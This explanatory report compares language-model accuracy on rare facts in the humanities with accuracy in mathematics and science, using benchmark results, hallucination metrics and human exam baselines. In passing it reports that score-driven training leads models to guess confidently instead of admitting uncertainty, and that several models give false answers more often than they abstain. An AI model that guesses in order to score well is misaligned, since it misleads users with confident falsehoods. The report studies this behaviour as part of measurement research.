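# Language model errors on rare facts in the humanities and social sciences, compared with performance in mathematics and science

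## What is being compared, and how a model comes to hold facts

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions from every academic discipline, but they answer some kinds much better than others. One sample question in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall across many fields, is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. The answer key lists Carl Ginet, although the thought experiment is usually associated with Alvin Goldman.

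Goldman (1976) published the fake-barn case in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*. Henry is driving through the countryside with his son and points out a barn, which he sees clearly. But the district is full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look exactly like barns from the road, and Henry would have taken any of those for a barn too. His belief is true and he has good grounds for it, yet many philosophers deny that he knows there is a barn there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), as revised in January 2026, credits Ginet with giving the case first and Goldman with publishing it. The spring 2024 version cited only "Goldman 1976" for the case. Goldman's note of thanks on the first page of his paper lists five people, but not Ginet. Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues (2014), in *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments*, name Goldman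 in their opening sentence and mention Ginet only in a footnote, where they add that Goldman himself gave him the credit in 2009.

The barn example therefore probably appears near "Goldman" far more often than near "Ginet" in a language model's training text, and nothing in the story of Henry helps the model choose between the two names.

A calculus exercise, by contrast, might ask for the area under the curve y = x² between x = 0 and x = 3. A function whose slope is x² is x³/3. It equals 9 at x = 3 and 0 at x = 0, so the area is 9. Anyone who doubts this can differentiate x³/3, or cut the region into thin strips and add up their areas. A model that has never seen the exercise before can still get it right. The answer about Ginet can't be worked out. A person who didn't know it would look it up, but a model can't do that in a closed-book test, where it answers without search or documents.

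### Pretraining and later training

A model acquires most of its facts in pretraining. Developers gather a huge body of text, and the model repeatedly predicts the next word in it (strictly, the next token, which is a word or a piece of one). After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the words that actually came next more likely. The association between fake barns and Ginet exists only as small adjustments to the parameters, to which many passages of text contribute, and not as an entry in a table. OpenAI stresses in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) that the statements in the training text are not labelled true or false. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on rare facts, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain that the average adjustment a fact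 causes is proportional to how often it occurs in the training text. Later adjustments from common material can overwrite the effect of a rare fact.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but doesn't yet behave like an assistant. Developers then train it further in stages called post-training. They give it good answers to imitate. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer is scored, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The score may come from a second model that predicts what human raters would prefer. Where a program can check the answer, the score may come from that program instead, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Some of the resulting models are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

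Researchers stress opposite effects of this second phase on how models answer questions about obscure facts. In Badhe and colleagues' account, training on human preferences pushes models to hedge or decline when a question is obscure, because a wrong answer is penalized more than a vague one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the paper behind OpenAI's article, that most tests developers use to judge their models give no credit for "I don't know", so tuning a model for high scores also trains it to guess. Both pressures can act on the same model, and their balance may differ between developers.

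### Derivable answers and arbitrary facts

An answer is derivable if reasoning can produce or check it, like the square root of 9. An arbitrary fact is one that reasoning cannot recover, such as a date, a name or an attribution. OpenAI illustrates the difference with pet photographs. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs from millions of labeled pictures. If the labels gave each pet's birthday instead, even a very advanced algorithm would keep making errors, because a pet's appearance doesn't reveal its birthday. Kalai and colleagues model arbitrary facts by choosing the correct answer to each question at random, independently of the others, so learning some answers doesn't help a program predict the rest.

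Some answers that look like trivia can be worked out. One of Kalai and colleagues' examples is the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK". A model that replies at once can miscount, partly because it receives the word in chunks rather than letter by letter. A reasoning model that first spells the word out arrives at the correct answer, one. Extra reasoning corrects this kind of mistake, but it doesn't help with a person's birthday, which can't be worked out.

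Every discipline, including mathematics and history, has both derivable answers and arbitrary facts. In philosophy, for example, one can derive whether the barn case refutes the definition of knowledge as a true belief, held on good grounds, that the person did not infer from anything false. Henry simply looks and infers nothing from a falsehood, so he satisfies the definition. If he still doesn't know, the definition fails. A model could work through that argument even if the name Ginet never appeared in its training data. Historians reason in the same way when they date a letter. If an undated letter refers to Elizabeth I as dead, it must date from 1603 or later, though this inference depends on an arbitrary fact, the year of her death.

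Mathematics and the sciences also have unrecoverable facts. Zorn's lemma, a standard tool of set theory, is named after Max Zorn, who published it in 1935, although Kazimierz Kuratowski had published a version in 1922. Someone who can prove the lemma can't work out this history from the proof. Jackson and colleagues' sample questions include one about the exact version of NumPy, a library for numerical computing, in which a certain function first accepted an empty list, and another about the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. An engineer could estimate the heating value but would have to look up the exact entry in the reference table.

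The mix still differs between disciplines, and tests probably exaggerate the difference. A test needs answers that a marker can score. A page of mathematical reasoning can end in a single number, but philosophical reasoning often ends in a claim that people dispute, such as whether Henry knows. When Colaço and colleagues presented a version of the case with houses instead of barns to people in streets and parks in New Jersey and New York, respondents on average leaned towards saying that the driver did know. Someone writing philosophy questions with one short, indisputable answer will tend to ask about names and dates. A low score on such a test could then reflect the kind of question more than the subject.

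### What counts as the long tail

A few facts appear constantly in any large body of text, and most hardly ever appear. These rare facts are called the long tail because they form a long, low strip on a chart that sorts facts from most to least frequent. Badhe and colleagues find no agreed definition of the long tail. Researchers usually measure rarity by counting, but some count tokens, some count mentions of a person or place, and others count documents.

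These counts can differ. Goldman is a well-known philosopher and the barns are a textbook example, so judging rarity by the topic's fame would make the question about them seem easy. But the statement that links the barns to Ginet is rare, and it competes with a much more common statement that is nearly true.

Badhe and colleagues hold that a fact must be rare to belong to the long tail, but that rarity alone doesn't describe the problem. They sort the tail by four further properties. The first is language. Far less text exists in Amharic and Sepedi than in English, and the software that cuts text into tokens was tuned on English, so it breaks words in those languages into many fragments. This category also includes dialects such as African American Vernacular English. The second is culture. Holidays in the United States fill far more web pages than equally important events in Sub-Saharan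 Africa or Southeast Asia. The third is domain, meaning specialised subjects that general text seldom covers, such as rare diseases, the procedural rules of lower courts and old craft techniques that few people ever wrote down.

Time is the last of the four, and it affects both recent and older facts. The "New Tail" covers events after the training text was collected. The "Forgotten Past" covers history that people seldom discuss online today, and the gaps are worst for regions whose archives digitised their records late or unevenly.

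The four properties can overlap. A land dispute in a small nineteenth-century principality, recorded only in a local language in an archive that nobody has scanned, has all of them. Only part of the tail lies in the humanities and social sciences. The Forgotten Past belongs mainly to history, but rare diseases belong to medicine, and the New Tail includes software libraries that change every few months. A comparison of disciplines that ignores how rare the facts are can't separate the effect of discipline from that of rarity.

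### Right answers, errors and abstentions

A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI's definition is close to this, but many researchers use the word more loosely. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) found that only 35% of recent papers on the subject define hallucination as confident incorrectness. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) applies the term both to statements that contradict known facts and to summaries that contradict the text they summarise. The definition affects what a score means, because a measure that also counts open expressions of doubt as hallucinations penalises a model for behaviour that would spare the user a false answer.

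*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* also divides confident errors into two kinds by rewording the question. An error is a "semantic illusion" if some rewording produces the right answer, and a "confabulation" if none does. A model that answers "Goldman" to one wording and "Ginet" to another holds the fact to some degree but doesn't recall it reliably.

Abstention means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the subject, defines it as refusal in the face of uncertainty. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) defines it slightly more broadly, as giving no definitive answer to a query that the model cannot reliably resolve. In practice, graders need a rule for borderline replies. Jackson and colleagues give their grader the example of a reply in which the model says it does not know who proposed the fake barn thought experiment, but that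 it could have been Goldman or Ginet. They class this reply as not attempted, even though it includes the right name.

Scores follow from counting. If c answers are correct, p partly correct and i incorrect, and the model abstains on a questions, Jackson and colleagues define

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of only the questions the model did not answer correctly, so it measures what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. OpenAI uses "rate of hallucination" differently, for wrong answers as a share of all questions. Three invented models, each with 100 questions and no partly correct answers, show the difference.

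| Invented model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 54 | 6 | 40% | 90% | 54% |
| B | 40 | 15 | 45 | 40% | 25% | 15% |
| C | 90 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 90% | 9% |

A and B hold the same number of facts, but A produces more than three times as many false statements. A and C have the same hallucination rate, but A gives a false answer in 54 cases out of 100 and C in 9.

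Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. A model that gives 20% confidence to its guesses about obscure philosophers and gets 20% of them right is well calibrated, even though most of its guesses are wrong. Partial knowledge can even make calibration harder. In OpenAI's example, a small model that knows no Māori can respond to a question in Māori by saying it doesn't know, while a model that knows a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

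### Three gaps between disciplines

The claim that models are "worse at history than at mathematics" can mean that they give fewer right answers in history. It can also mean that when they miss a history question, they more often give a confident wrong answer instead of abstaining. Or it can mean that they perform worse relative to people, which requires a human baseline, the score of a stated group of people on the same questions.

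None of these implies the others. Suppose a model gets 80% of a mathematics exam right and 60% of a history exam, an accuracy gap of 20 points. Its hallucination rate could still be higher in mathematics, if it gave wrong answers to nearly all the mathematics questions it missed but abstained on most of the history questions it missed. If mathematicians average 95% on the first exam and historians 40% on the second, the model trails the specialists in mathematics and beats them in history. A domain profile, which lists a model's scores by discipline, shows only the gap in whatever score it reports. That gap also depends on how hard each exam was, and a history question and an algebra question may not be equally difficult.

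In this report, the humanities are history, philosophy, literature, languages, religion and the arts. The social sciences are economics, political science, sociology, anthropology and psychology. STEM covers mathematics, the natural sciences, engineering and computing. The report treats law, medicine and business separately, as professional fields. Test makers group subjects differently. Jackson and colleagues combine the humanities and social sciences but keep law separate, while other tests include law in the humanities. Tests may also group psychology with health subjects and economics with business.

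Jackson and colleagues do not allow most of their questions to depend on the details of one particular source, but they make an exception for law because lawyers need to know section and provision numbers. These numbers are purely arbitrary facts, so moving law into or out of the humanities changes what a humanities average measures.

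## Tests that put the same models through many disciplines

Several large tests compare disciplines in the most direct way, by giving the same models questions from all of them and marking every answer in the same way. Their results by subject are less informative than they look, mainly because the test makers kept the questions that earlier models got wrong.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 2,500 questions on more than a hundred subjects, from mathematics and chemistry to musicology, poetry and classical ballet. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI ran the project because leading models already scored above 90% on older tests. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes.

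Every question needs one short answer that a program can mark. Reviewers gave zero to questions that asked for a proof, an explanation or a theory, and to questions about what is ethical. In philosophy and psychology, they usually checked that the contributor's explanation cited a book, a paper or a standard theory. The guidelines welcome precise historical details, trivia and local customs, but for mathematics the organisers wanted very hard problems that test deep reasoning. Most of the mathematics questions therefore have derivable answers, while many of the humanities questions probably depend on arbitrary facts.

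The division between recall in the humanities and reasoning in the sciences has exceptions, though. One sample question gives a verse of Psalm 104 in Hebrew and asks for all the closed syllables (those ending in a consonant sound), according to recent research on the medieval Tiberian pronunciation. A model has to know the research and then apply it to each syllable. A sample question from ecology asks how many paired tendons a certain small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, a number that a model couldn't work out by reasoning.

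Phan and colleagues report accuracy in eight categories. The table shows four of them and leaves out the roughly 14% of questions that require an image. The models date from January 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Used to screen the questions | Mathematics | Physics | Engineering | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.3% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 3.8% | 4.5% | 9.7% | 6.7% |
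| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 5.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 7.4% | 6.9% | 4.8% | 8.8% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.2% | 4.5% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 8.1% | 4.5% | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 9.1% | 5.4% | 14.5% | 10.4% |
| o3-mini (high) | No | 18.6% | 15.3% | 6.5% | 5.2% |

OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini had the widest gap, scoring 18.6% in mathematics and 5.2% in the humanities. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored slightly higher in the humanities (10.4%) than in mathematics (9.1%), as did OpenAI's o1 (8.8% and 7.4%).

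Even o3-mini's scores don't divide neatly between STEM and the humanities. Only its physics score was close to its mathematics score. It did almost as badly in engineering as in the humanities, and its scores in biology and medicine (10.0%), chemistry (9.0%) and computing (8.4%) were all closer to its humanities score than to its mathematics score.

These are small numbers of right answers. All eight humanities scores match whole numbers out of 193, so the category almost certainly held 193 text-only questions. o3-mini got 10 of them right and DeepSeek-R1 got 20. If the 193 questions are a random draw from a much larger stock of similar questions, the 95% margin of error on a score p is

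1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 193)

This comes to about 3.1 percentage points for o3-mini, 4.3 for DeepSeek-R1 and 4.0 for o1. DeepSeek-R1 and o1 scored only 1.3 and 1.4 points higher in the humanities than in mathematics, so chance could easily explain both differences. o3-mini's gap of 13.4 points is too large for that, since the margin on the difference would be about 6 points even if the mathematics category had been as small as the humanities one.

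The engineering category is even smaller. Judging from the scores, it appears to have 62 questions. DeepSeek-R1 has the best engineering score in the table, 14.5%, which would be nine correct answers, with a margin of error of nearly 9 percentage points.

Some of the official answers may be wrong. Reviewers did not have to verify a contributor's full solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. The organisers later audited 200 questions and estimated that experts disagreed with the official answer on 15.4% of the public set. The figure was about 18% for a subset covering biology, chemistry and health. If the rate is also different in the humanities, the highest score a perfect model could get would differ between categories.

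### How screening by difficulty distorts the comparison

Before human review, the submission system tested each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also on o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no image. A question with an exact answer could go forward only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could go forward if at most one model got it right, to allow for lucky guesses. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached the human reviewers.

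Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about o1 from its row in the table. The model had already failed every exact-answer question in the test, in every subject. Its 17 right answers in the humanities came from multiple-choice questions, which could be included even if o1 had answered them correctly during screening, or from questions it happened to get right on a second try. The same applies to the other three models used to screen the questions. Phan and colleagues warn against reading much into small changes in accuracy near zero.

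o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did not take part in the screening, so their scores do carry information, but it isn't information about how good they are at each subject. An invented example shows why. Suppose contributors write 1,000 algebra questions and 1,000 history questions. The screening models get 800 of the algebra questions and 400 of the history questions right, so the test keeps 200 in algebra and 600 in history. A new model then arrives. It can answer everything the old models could, plus 20 of the remaining algebra questions and 150 of the remaining history questions.

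| Invented example | Algebra | History |
|---|---|---|
| New model, all 1,000 questions | 82% | 55% |
| New model, screened questions only | 10% | 25% |

The new model is 27 points better at algebra than at history, yet it scores 15 points higher in history on the screened test. A score on screened questions measures how well a new model handles material that earlier models got wrong, so it is closer to a measure of progress than of ability.

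Read this way, o3-mini's scores suggest that by January 2025 OpenAI had improved its models much more in mathematics and physics than in the humanities. They don't show how large the gap between the subjects was to begin with. A better guide to that would be the number of attempts contributors in each subject needed to find a question that every model got wrong.

A second screening, after release, probably also affected the subjects unequally. The organisers looked for questions that a model answered correctly only with web search, checked these by hand, and removed the ones that a search easily answered. Web pages often contain facts about minor composers but rarely the answers to hard calculations. The remaining factual questions are therefore likely to be about rarer and more specialised facts than a historian or musicologist would normally ask about.

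### Larger tests and later scores

A bigger test would reduce the margin of error for a subject only if it included more questions on that subject. *SuperGPQA* (2025), a multiple-choice test spanning 285 graduate disciplines, has 26,529 questions. About two-thirds of them belong to science and engineering, so the overall score mostly reflects performance in those fields. History has 674 questions, philosophy 347 and sociology 143. A sociology score of 60% would still have a margin of error of 8 points either way.

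*MorphoBench* (2025), a test with adjustable difficulty, produced a much narrower gap for a more recent model. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57.5% in mathematics and 52.8% in social sciences. The whole test has only about 1,300 questions. Even if they were split evenly between these two subjects, a difference of 4.7 points would fall within the margin of error, so the result is compatible with no gap.

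The best result in the original paper was o3-mini's 13.4%. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* with 55.5% on the 2,158 text-only questions, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 54.9%. The leaderboard gives only an overall score for each model, and category scores for 2026 models are hard to find.

The humanities account for 193 questions, about 9% of the text-only set, so getting all of them right instead of all wrong would raise a model's overall score by only about 9 points. Claude Fable 5 has evidently made large gains in mathematics or the sciences to reach 55.5% overall, but its score on the humanities questions could be almost anything.

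HLE-Diamond, a revised version of the exam, divides its questions into reasoning and knowledge, which may prove more useful than dividing them by subject. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes it as a set of 500 questions of each kind, which the exam's makers selected and cleaned with help from research communities. Artificial Analysis reports a score for each half. The split is close to the distinction between derivable answers and arbitrary facts, so if each half were also sorted by subject, the scores could show how much of the difference between subjects comes from the kind of question.

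### Counting wrong answers separately

Humanity's Last Exam asks a model for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score between 0% and 100%, and it scores "I don't know" the same as a mistake. Phan and colleagues found from the confidence scores that early models judged their own answers badly, with calibration errors between 73 and 89 points. A model that claimed 90% confidence in every answer and got 10% of them right would have an error of 80 points. Phan and colleagues report these errors only for the test as a whole, so the results don't show whether the models were more overconfident in the humanities than in mathematics.

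Jackson and colleagues designed AA-Omniscience to separate wrong answers from abstentions. The original version, which Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. Models answer without consulting outside sources. The prompt includes the topic, an instruction to give only the answer, and a statement that it is better to admit not knowing than to answer wrongly.

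An automated system running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the unclear ones. One draft asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, the limit on which losses count when a contract is broken. Many cases fit that description, so the system changed the question to ask for the case that the Privy Council, a British court of appeal, decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation last changed because the answer depended on one particular source.

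A second model grades each reply. With c, p, i and a again counting the correct, partly correct, incorrect and abstaining replies, the headline score is

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and an abstention or a partly correct answer earns nothing. The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero.

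In the November 2025 results, GPT-5 at its "high" reasoning setting tied with xAI's Grok 4 for the highest accuracy of any model, at 39%. Its hallucination rate was 81%. That rate applies only to the 61% of questions it didn't get right, so GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions (0.81 × 61%). It abstained or gave a partly correct answer on the remaining 12%. Its index was about 39 − 49 = −10, which is negative because it gave more wrong answers than correct ones.

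With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, a model that has a probability q of being right gains q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 points on average by answering, so guessing raises its expected score only when q is above one half. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could deduct half a point instead. Guessing would then help whenever q is above one third, and a model that answered everything and got half of it right would score 25 instead of 0.

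A program that abstained on every question would score exactly 0 on the index, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the first results, behind Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. The most cautious real model declined only 58% of the questions. A low hallucination rate on its own can be just as misleading, because it doesn't measure how much a model knows. In Jackson and colleagues' results for September 2026, a model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%.

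### Scores from November 2025 to October 2026

By September 2026, the leading scores on the original 6,000 questions had all changed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest index, 44. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, and an index of 43. Together, these two figures imply that it answered about 24% of all questions incorrectly.

Artificial Analysis replaced the question set in October 2026 with a new version of 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published, corrected ambiguous or mistaken ones, and added new ones. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, most models score lower on the new set because the questions changed, so scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

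In the table below, a tilde marks a figure that follows by arithmetic from the published ones.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Original, Nov 2025 | 39% | 81% | ~49% | ~−10 |
| Grok 4 | Original, Nov 2025 | 39% | 64% | ~39% | ~0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original, Nov 2025 | 36% | 48% | ~31% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Original, Nov 2025 | 16% | 26% | ~22% | ~−6 |
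| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original, Sept 2026 | 67% | ~73% | ~24% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Version 1.1, Oct 2026 | 68% | ~69% | ~22% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | Version 1.1, Oct 2026 | ~59% | 11% | ~5% | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 knows far more than Claude 4.1 Opus did, but when it lacks the right answer, it gives a wrong one instead of abstaining about 73% of the time, compared with 48% for the older model. So the share of false answers fell only from about 31% to 24%, while accuracy nearly doubled. At the older model's rate, Fable 5.1 would have been wrong on about 16% of the questions. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the newer model, because the questions it still misses are harder on average. It may also partly know the answers to many of them, which makes abstaining harder.

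Gemini 4 Carbon shows that a model can combine broad knowledge with caution. It answers roughly 59% of the questions correctly, fewer than Claude Fable 5.1, but gives a wrong answer to only about 5%. If asked about an obscure treaty, Claude Fable 5.1 is more likely than Gemini 4 Carbon to give the correct answer, but also several times more likely to give a false one.

General ability is a poor guide to either quality. In the first results, Jackson and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B, an older model from Meta, scored higher on the index than Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI with broader abilities. Some other models that did well on reasoning and coding tests, such as gpt-oss-120b, scored poorly on the index because they guessed so often.

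Raising Claude Fable 5.1 from its second-highest effort setting to its highest improved its accuracy by only one percentage point on each question set, so longer reasoning seems to add little at that level. This fits the idea that extra reasoning helps much less with arbitrary facts than with answers that can be derived, but the two settings are too close together to test the idea well.

### Why the domain chart does not rank the domains

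AA-Omniscience looks ideal for comparing disciplines because nearly all of its questions ask for a short exact answer, such as a date, name, number or place. Its mathematics questions also test recall instead of proofs. If models scored differently across its domains, less of the gap would therefore come from some answers being derivable and others being arbitrary facts. That distinction complicates any interpretation of results from Humanity's Last Exam.

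But its chart of results by domain can't show such a difference, because Artificial Analysis rescales the scores within each domain and colors them from the strongest green for the best model to the strongest red for the worst. If the index ran from −60 to 5 in the humanities and social sciences, and from −30 to 35 in science, engineering and mathematics, the two columns of the chart could look identical even if every model did much worse on the humanities questions. The October 2026 version still uses this scaling.

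The chart shows which models are relatively strong in each domain. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Some weaker models were just as uneven. Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. So developers' choices affect which domains a model is strong in, and one model's strengths and weaknesses can't be taken as typical of others.

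Artificial Analysis publishes a sample of the questions, so anyone could run a model on it and calculate unscaled domain scores. In the original version, the sample had 600 questions across six domains. Jackson and colleagues warn that these are enough to estimate a model's overall result but too few for reliable results by domain.

Unscaled scores on the full set could still mislead, because this test, too, was screened for difficulty. Its makers tried the questions on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the set hard. The October 2026 revision repeated this process and removed questions that had become too easy. If models had by then mastered more of the science questions than of the humanities questions, removing those questions would have lowered science scores more than humanities scores and hidden part of the gap.

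The marking rules are also stricter for some kinds of answer than others. The grader accepts misspelled names if they clearly refer to the right person. A numerical answer has to be correct to the last significant figure in the key, and a version or section number has to match exactly. In one example from the grading instructions, "1.5" is wrong because the key is "1.5.0". Philosophy questions that ask for names are therefore marked more leniently than software and law questions that ask for version or section numbers.

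Finally, the humanities questions in AA-Omniscience probably cover only part of the long tail. Jackson and colleagues chose the domains partly for their economic importance and favoured up-to-date sources, many of them from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. All the questions are in English. One sample question asks for the acronym of a tool in the IAD framework, which political scientists use to study institutions (the answer is NAS, for "network of action situations"). This knowledge is specialised, but researchers write about it in English and publish it online. A test built from the sources they favoured would seldom ask about facts that aren't available online, such as the details of a land dispute recorded only in an unscanned local archive.

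School and university entrance exams avoid the screening problem, since examiners write them for people and don't discard the questions that models can answer. They also come with human candidates' results on the same paper, which neither AA-Omniscience nor Humanity's Last Exam reports for each subject.

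## Comparisons with human candidates and experts

Candidates' exam results show how much harder people find one subject than another. Japanese university applicants take the Common Test every January. *2026年 共通テスト 小問別正答率* (2026), by the educational publisher Obunsha, breaks down every candidate's answers in 19 subjects. Of the seven questions with the fewest correct answers, five were in mathematics, and only 2.68% of candidates solved the hardest of them. The easiest question was in Japanese, and 96.66% got it right. A raw score of 70% is therefore hard to interpret without the scores of people who took the same exam.

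### Computing a profile relative to people

One common correction is the standard score:

z = (model's score − candidates' mean) / candidates' standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the candidates' scores spread around their mean. The figures below are invented.

| Invented example | Model | Candidates' mean | Standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 70 | 35 | 15 | +2.3 |
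| Humanities | 88 | 64 | 14 | +1.7 |

The model scores 18 points higher in the humanities than in mathematics, but it ranks higher among human candidates in mathematics. If the candidates' scores follow a bell curve, about 1% of them would beat it in mathematics and about 4% in the humanities.

The model's percentile is the share of candidates it beats. It gives the same kind of comparison without assuming a bell curve. For the Common Test, Obunsha's *2026年共通テストの結果を総まとめ！* (2026) lists the marks that separate nine bands of candidates in each subject. The top band contains roughly the best 4% of candidates, the second the next 7% and the third the next 12%. A mark of 85 out of 100 falls in different bands depending on the subject.

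| Common Test 2026 | Candidates' mean | Lowest mark in top band | Band for a mark of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 45.55 | 81 | Top |
| Mathematics I and A | 47.20 | 82 | Top |
| World history | 60.88 | 88 | Second |
| Japanese history | 62.29 | 91 | Second |
| Chemistry | 56.86 | 94 | Third |
| English reading | 62.81 | 97 | Third |

A model that scored 85 in all six subjects would do better against human candidates in some subjects than in others. Adjusting for human performance doesn't favour STEM subjects as a group, since physics and chemistry end up at opposite ends of the ranking. Comparing mean marks isn't enough, because chemistry candidates had a lower average than world history candidates but more very high marks.

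These bands compare the model with a different group of candidates in each subject. About 343,000 people took Mathematics I and A, but only 78,710 took world history, and most candidates choose subjects to suit the degree they want. A physics percentile therefore ranks the model mostly against people who plan to study science. Brazil's national exam avoids much of this problem because all its candidates take the same four sections.

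### Brazil and Spain, from the 2022 exam to August 2025

That exam is the Exame Nacional do Ensino Médio, or ENEM, which millions of Brazilians take to enter university. Locatelli, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures*, gave the 2022 exam to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and MariTalk, a model trained on Portuguese text. They used the version for candidates with impaired vision, which describes every image in words. The government also publishes the candidates' anonymised answers and social backgrounds, so the researchers could sort the candidates into eight levels of socioeconomic status.

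| ENEM 2022, correct | Languages | Humanities | Natural sciences | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 87% | 58% | 29% |
| GPT-4 | 84% | 93% | 71% | 23% |
| MariTalk | 82% | 95% | 72% | 29% |
| Students, lowest level | 68% | 66% | 24% | 27% |
| Students, highest level | 90% | 88% | 60% | 68% |

GPT-4 scored 22 points lower in the natural sciences than in the humanities. Relative to students, however, the natural sciences were its best section. It beat the most privileged students by 11 points in the natural sciences and by 5 in the humanities, and its lead was larger in the natural sciences at all eight levels of privilege. Mathematics was its worst section both in raw score and relative to students, and it scored lower there than even the least privileged group.

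Locatelli and colleagues label the student figures as average shares of correct answers, but each figure equals a whole number of questions divided by the number of questions in the section, cut off after two decimals. The 27% in mathematics, for instance, is 12 out of 44. Averages over thousands of students wouldn't all come out that way. The figures are more likely the shares of questions on which a group's most popular answer was right, which would exaggerate how well a typical student does in the easier sections. The study also reports no standard deviations, so readers can't calculate z-scores from its results.

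GPT-4's 23% is also barely above the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. Locatelli and colleagues let the models produce only a single token, the letter of the answer. This limit makes little difference on a sample humanities question about two sisters whom neither Lebanon nor Syria would register at birth (the answer is "stateless"), but it is a serious handicap on a calculation with several steps. The result therefore shows how GPT-4 did at mathematics without writing out any working, and some of the gap between the subjects comes from the single-token limit.

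Spanish exams put mathematics last again. Sánchez Salido, Morante and colleagues (2024), in *Bilingual Evaluation of Language Models on General Knowledge in University Entrance Exams*, collected 1,003 multiple-choice questions from the entrance course for over-25s at UNED, Spain's national distance-learning university. They named the collection UNED-ACCESS 2024. Some subjects offer three options per question and others four, so the researchers corrected for guessing. If a is the share of right answers and m the number of options,

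kappa = (a − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

Claude 3 Opus, the best of the twelve models, got 15 of the 24 advanced mathematics questions right in Spanish (62.5%). Because each question had three options, this gives a kappa of only 0.44, on a scale where guessing averages 0 and a perfect exam scores 1. Its kappa was 0.69 in ordinary mathematics and 0.84 in literature.

Claude 3 Opus's other scores don't fit a division between the humanities and STEM. It scored 1.00 in biochemistry, 0.98 in computing and 0.96 in biology, all above its score in literature. In Spanish language, where questions test spelling, accents and grammar, it scored 0.67, slightly below its score in ordinary mathematics. Sánchez Salido and colleagues describe the biochemistry questions as mostly memorisation and the mathematics questions as reasoning, and they too asked only for the letter of the answer. In 2024, then, models did best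 where they could recall a well-known fact, whatever the subject. The study doesn't include human candidates' scores, so we can't tell from it whether people found advanced mathematics just as hard.

By August 2025 the best models had closed the gap. *Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025) tested twenty models on 4,515 questions from five Brazilian entrance exams, including ENEM and the exams of two military engineering schools. Average accuracy was 93.9% in the human sciences (history, geography, sociology and philosophy) and 62.7% in mathematics. But OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 93.8% in mathematics, and DeepSeek's reasoning model 93.7%. The low mathematics average came from models that lacked the training, described in a later section, that produced these higher scores.

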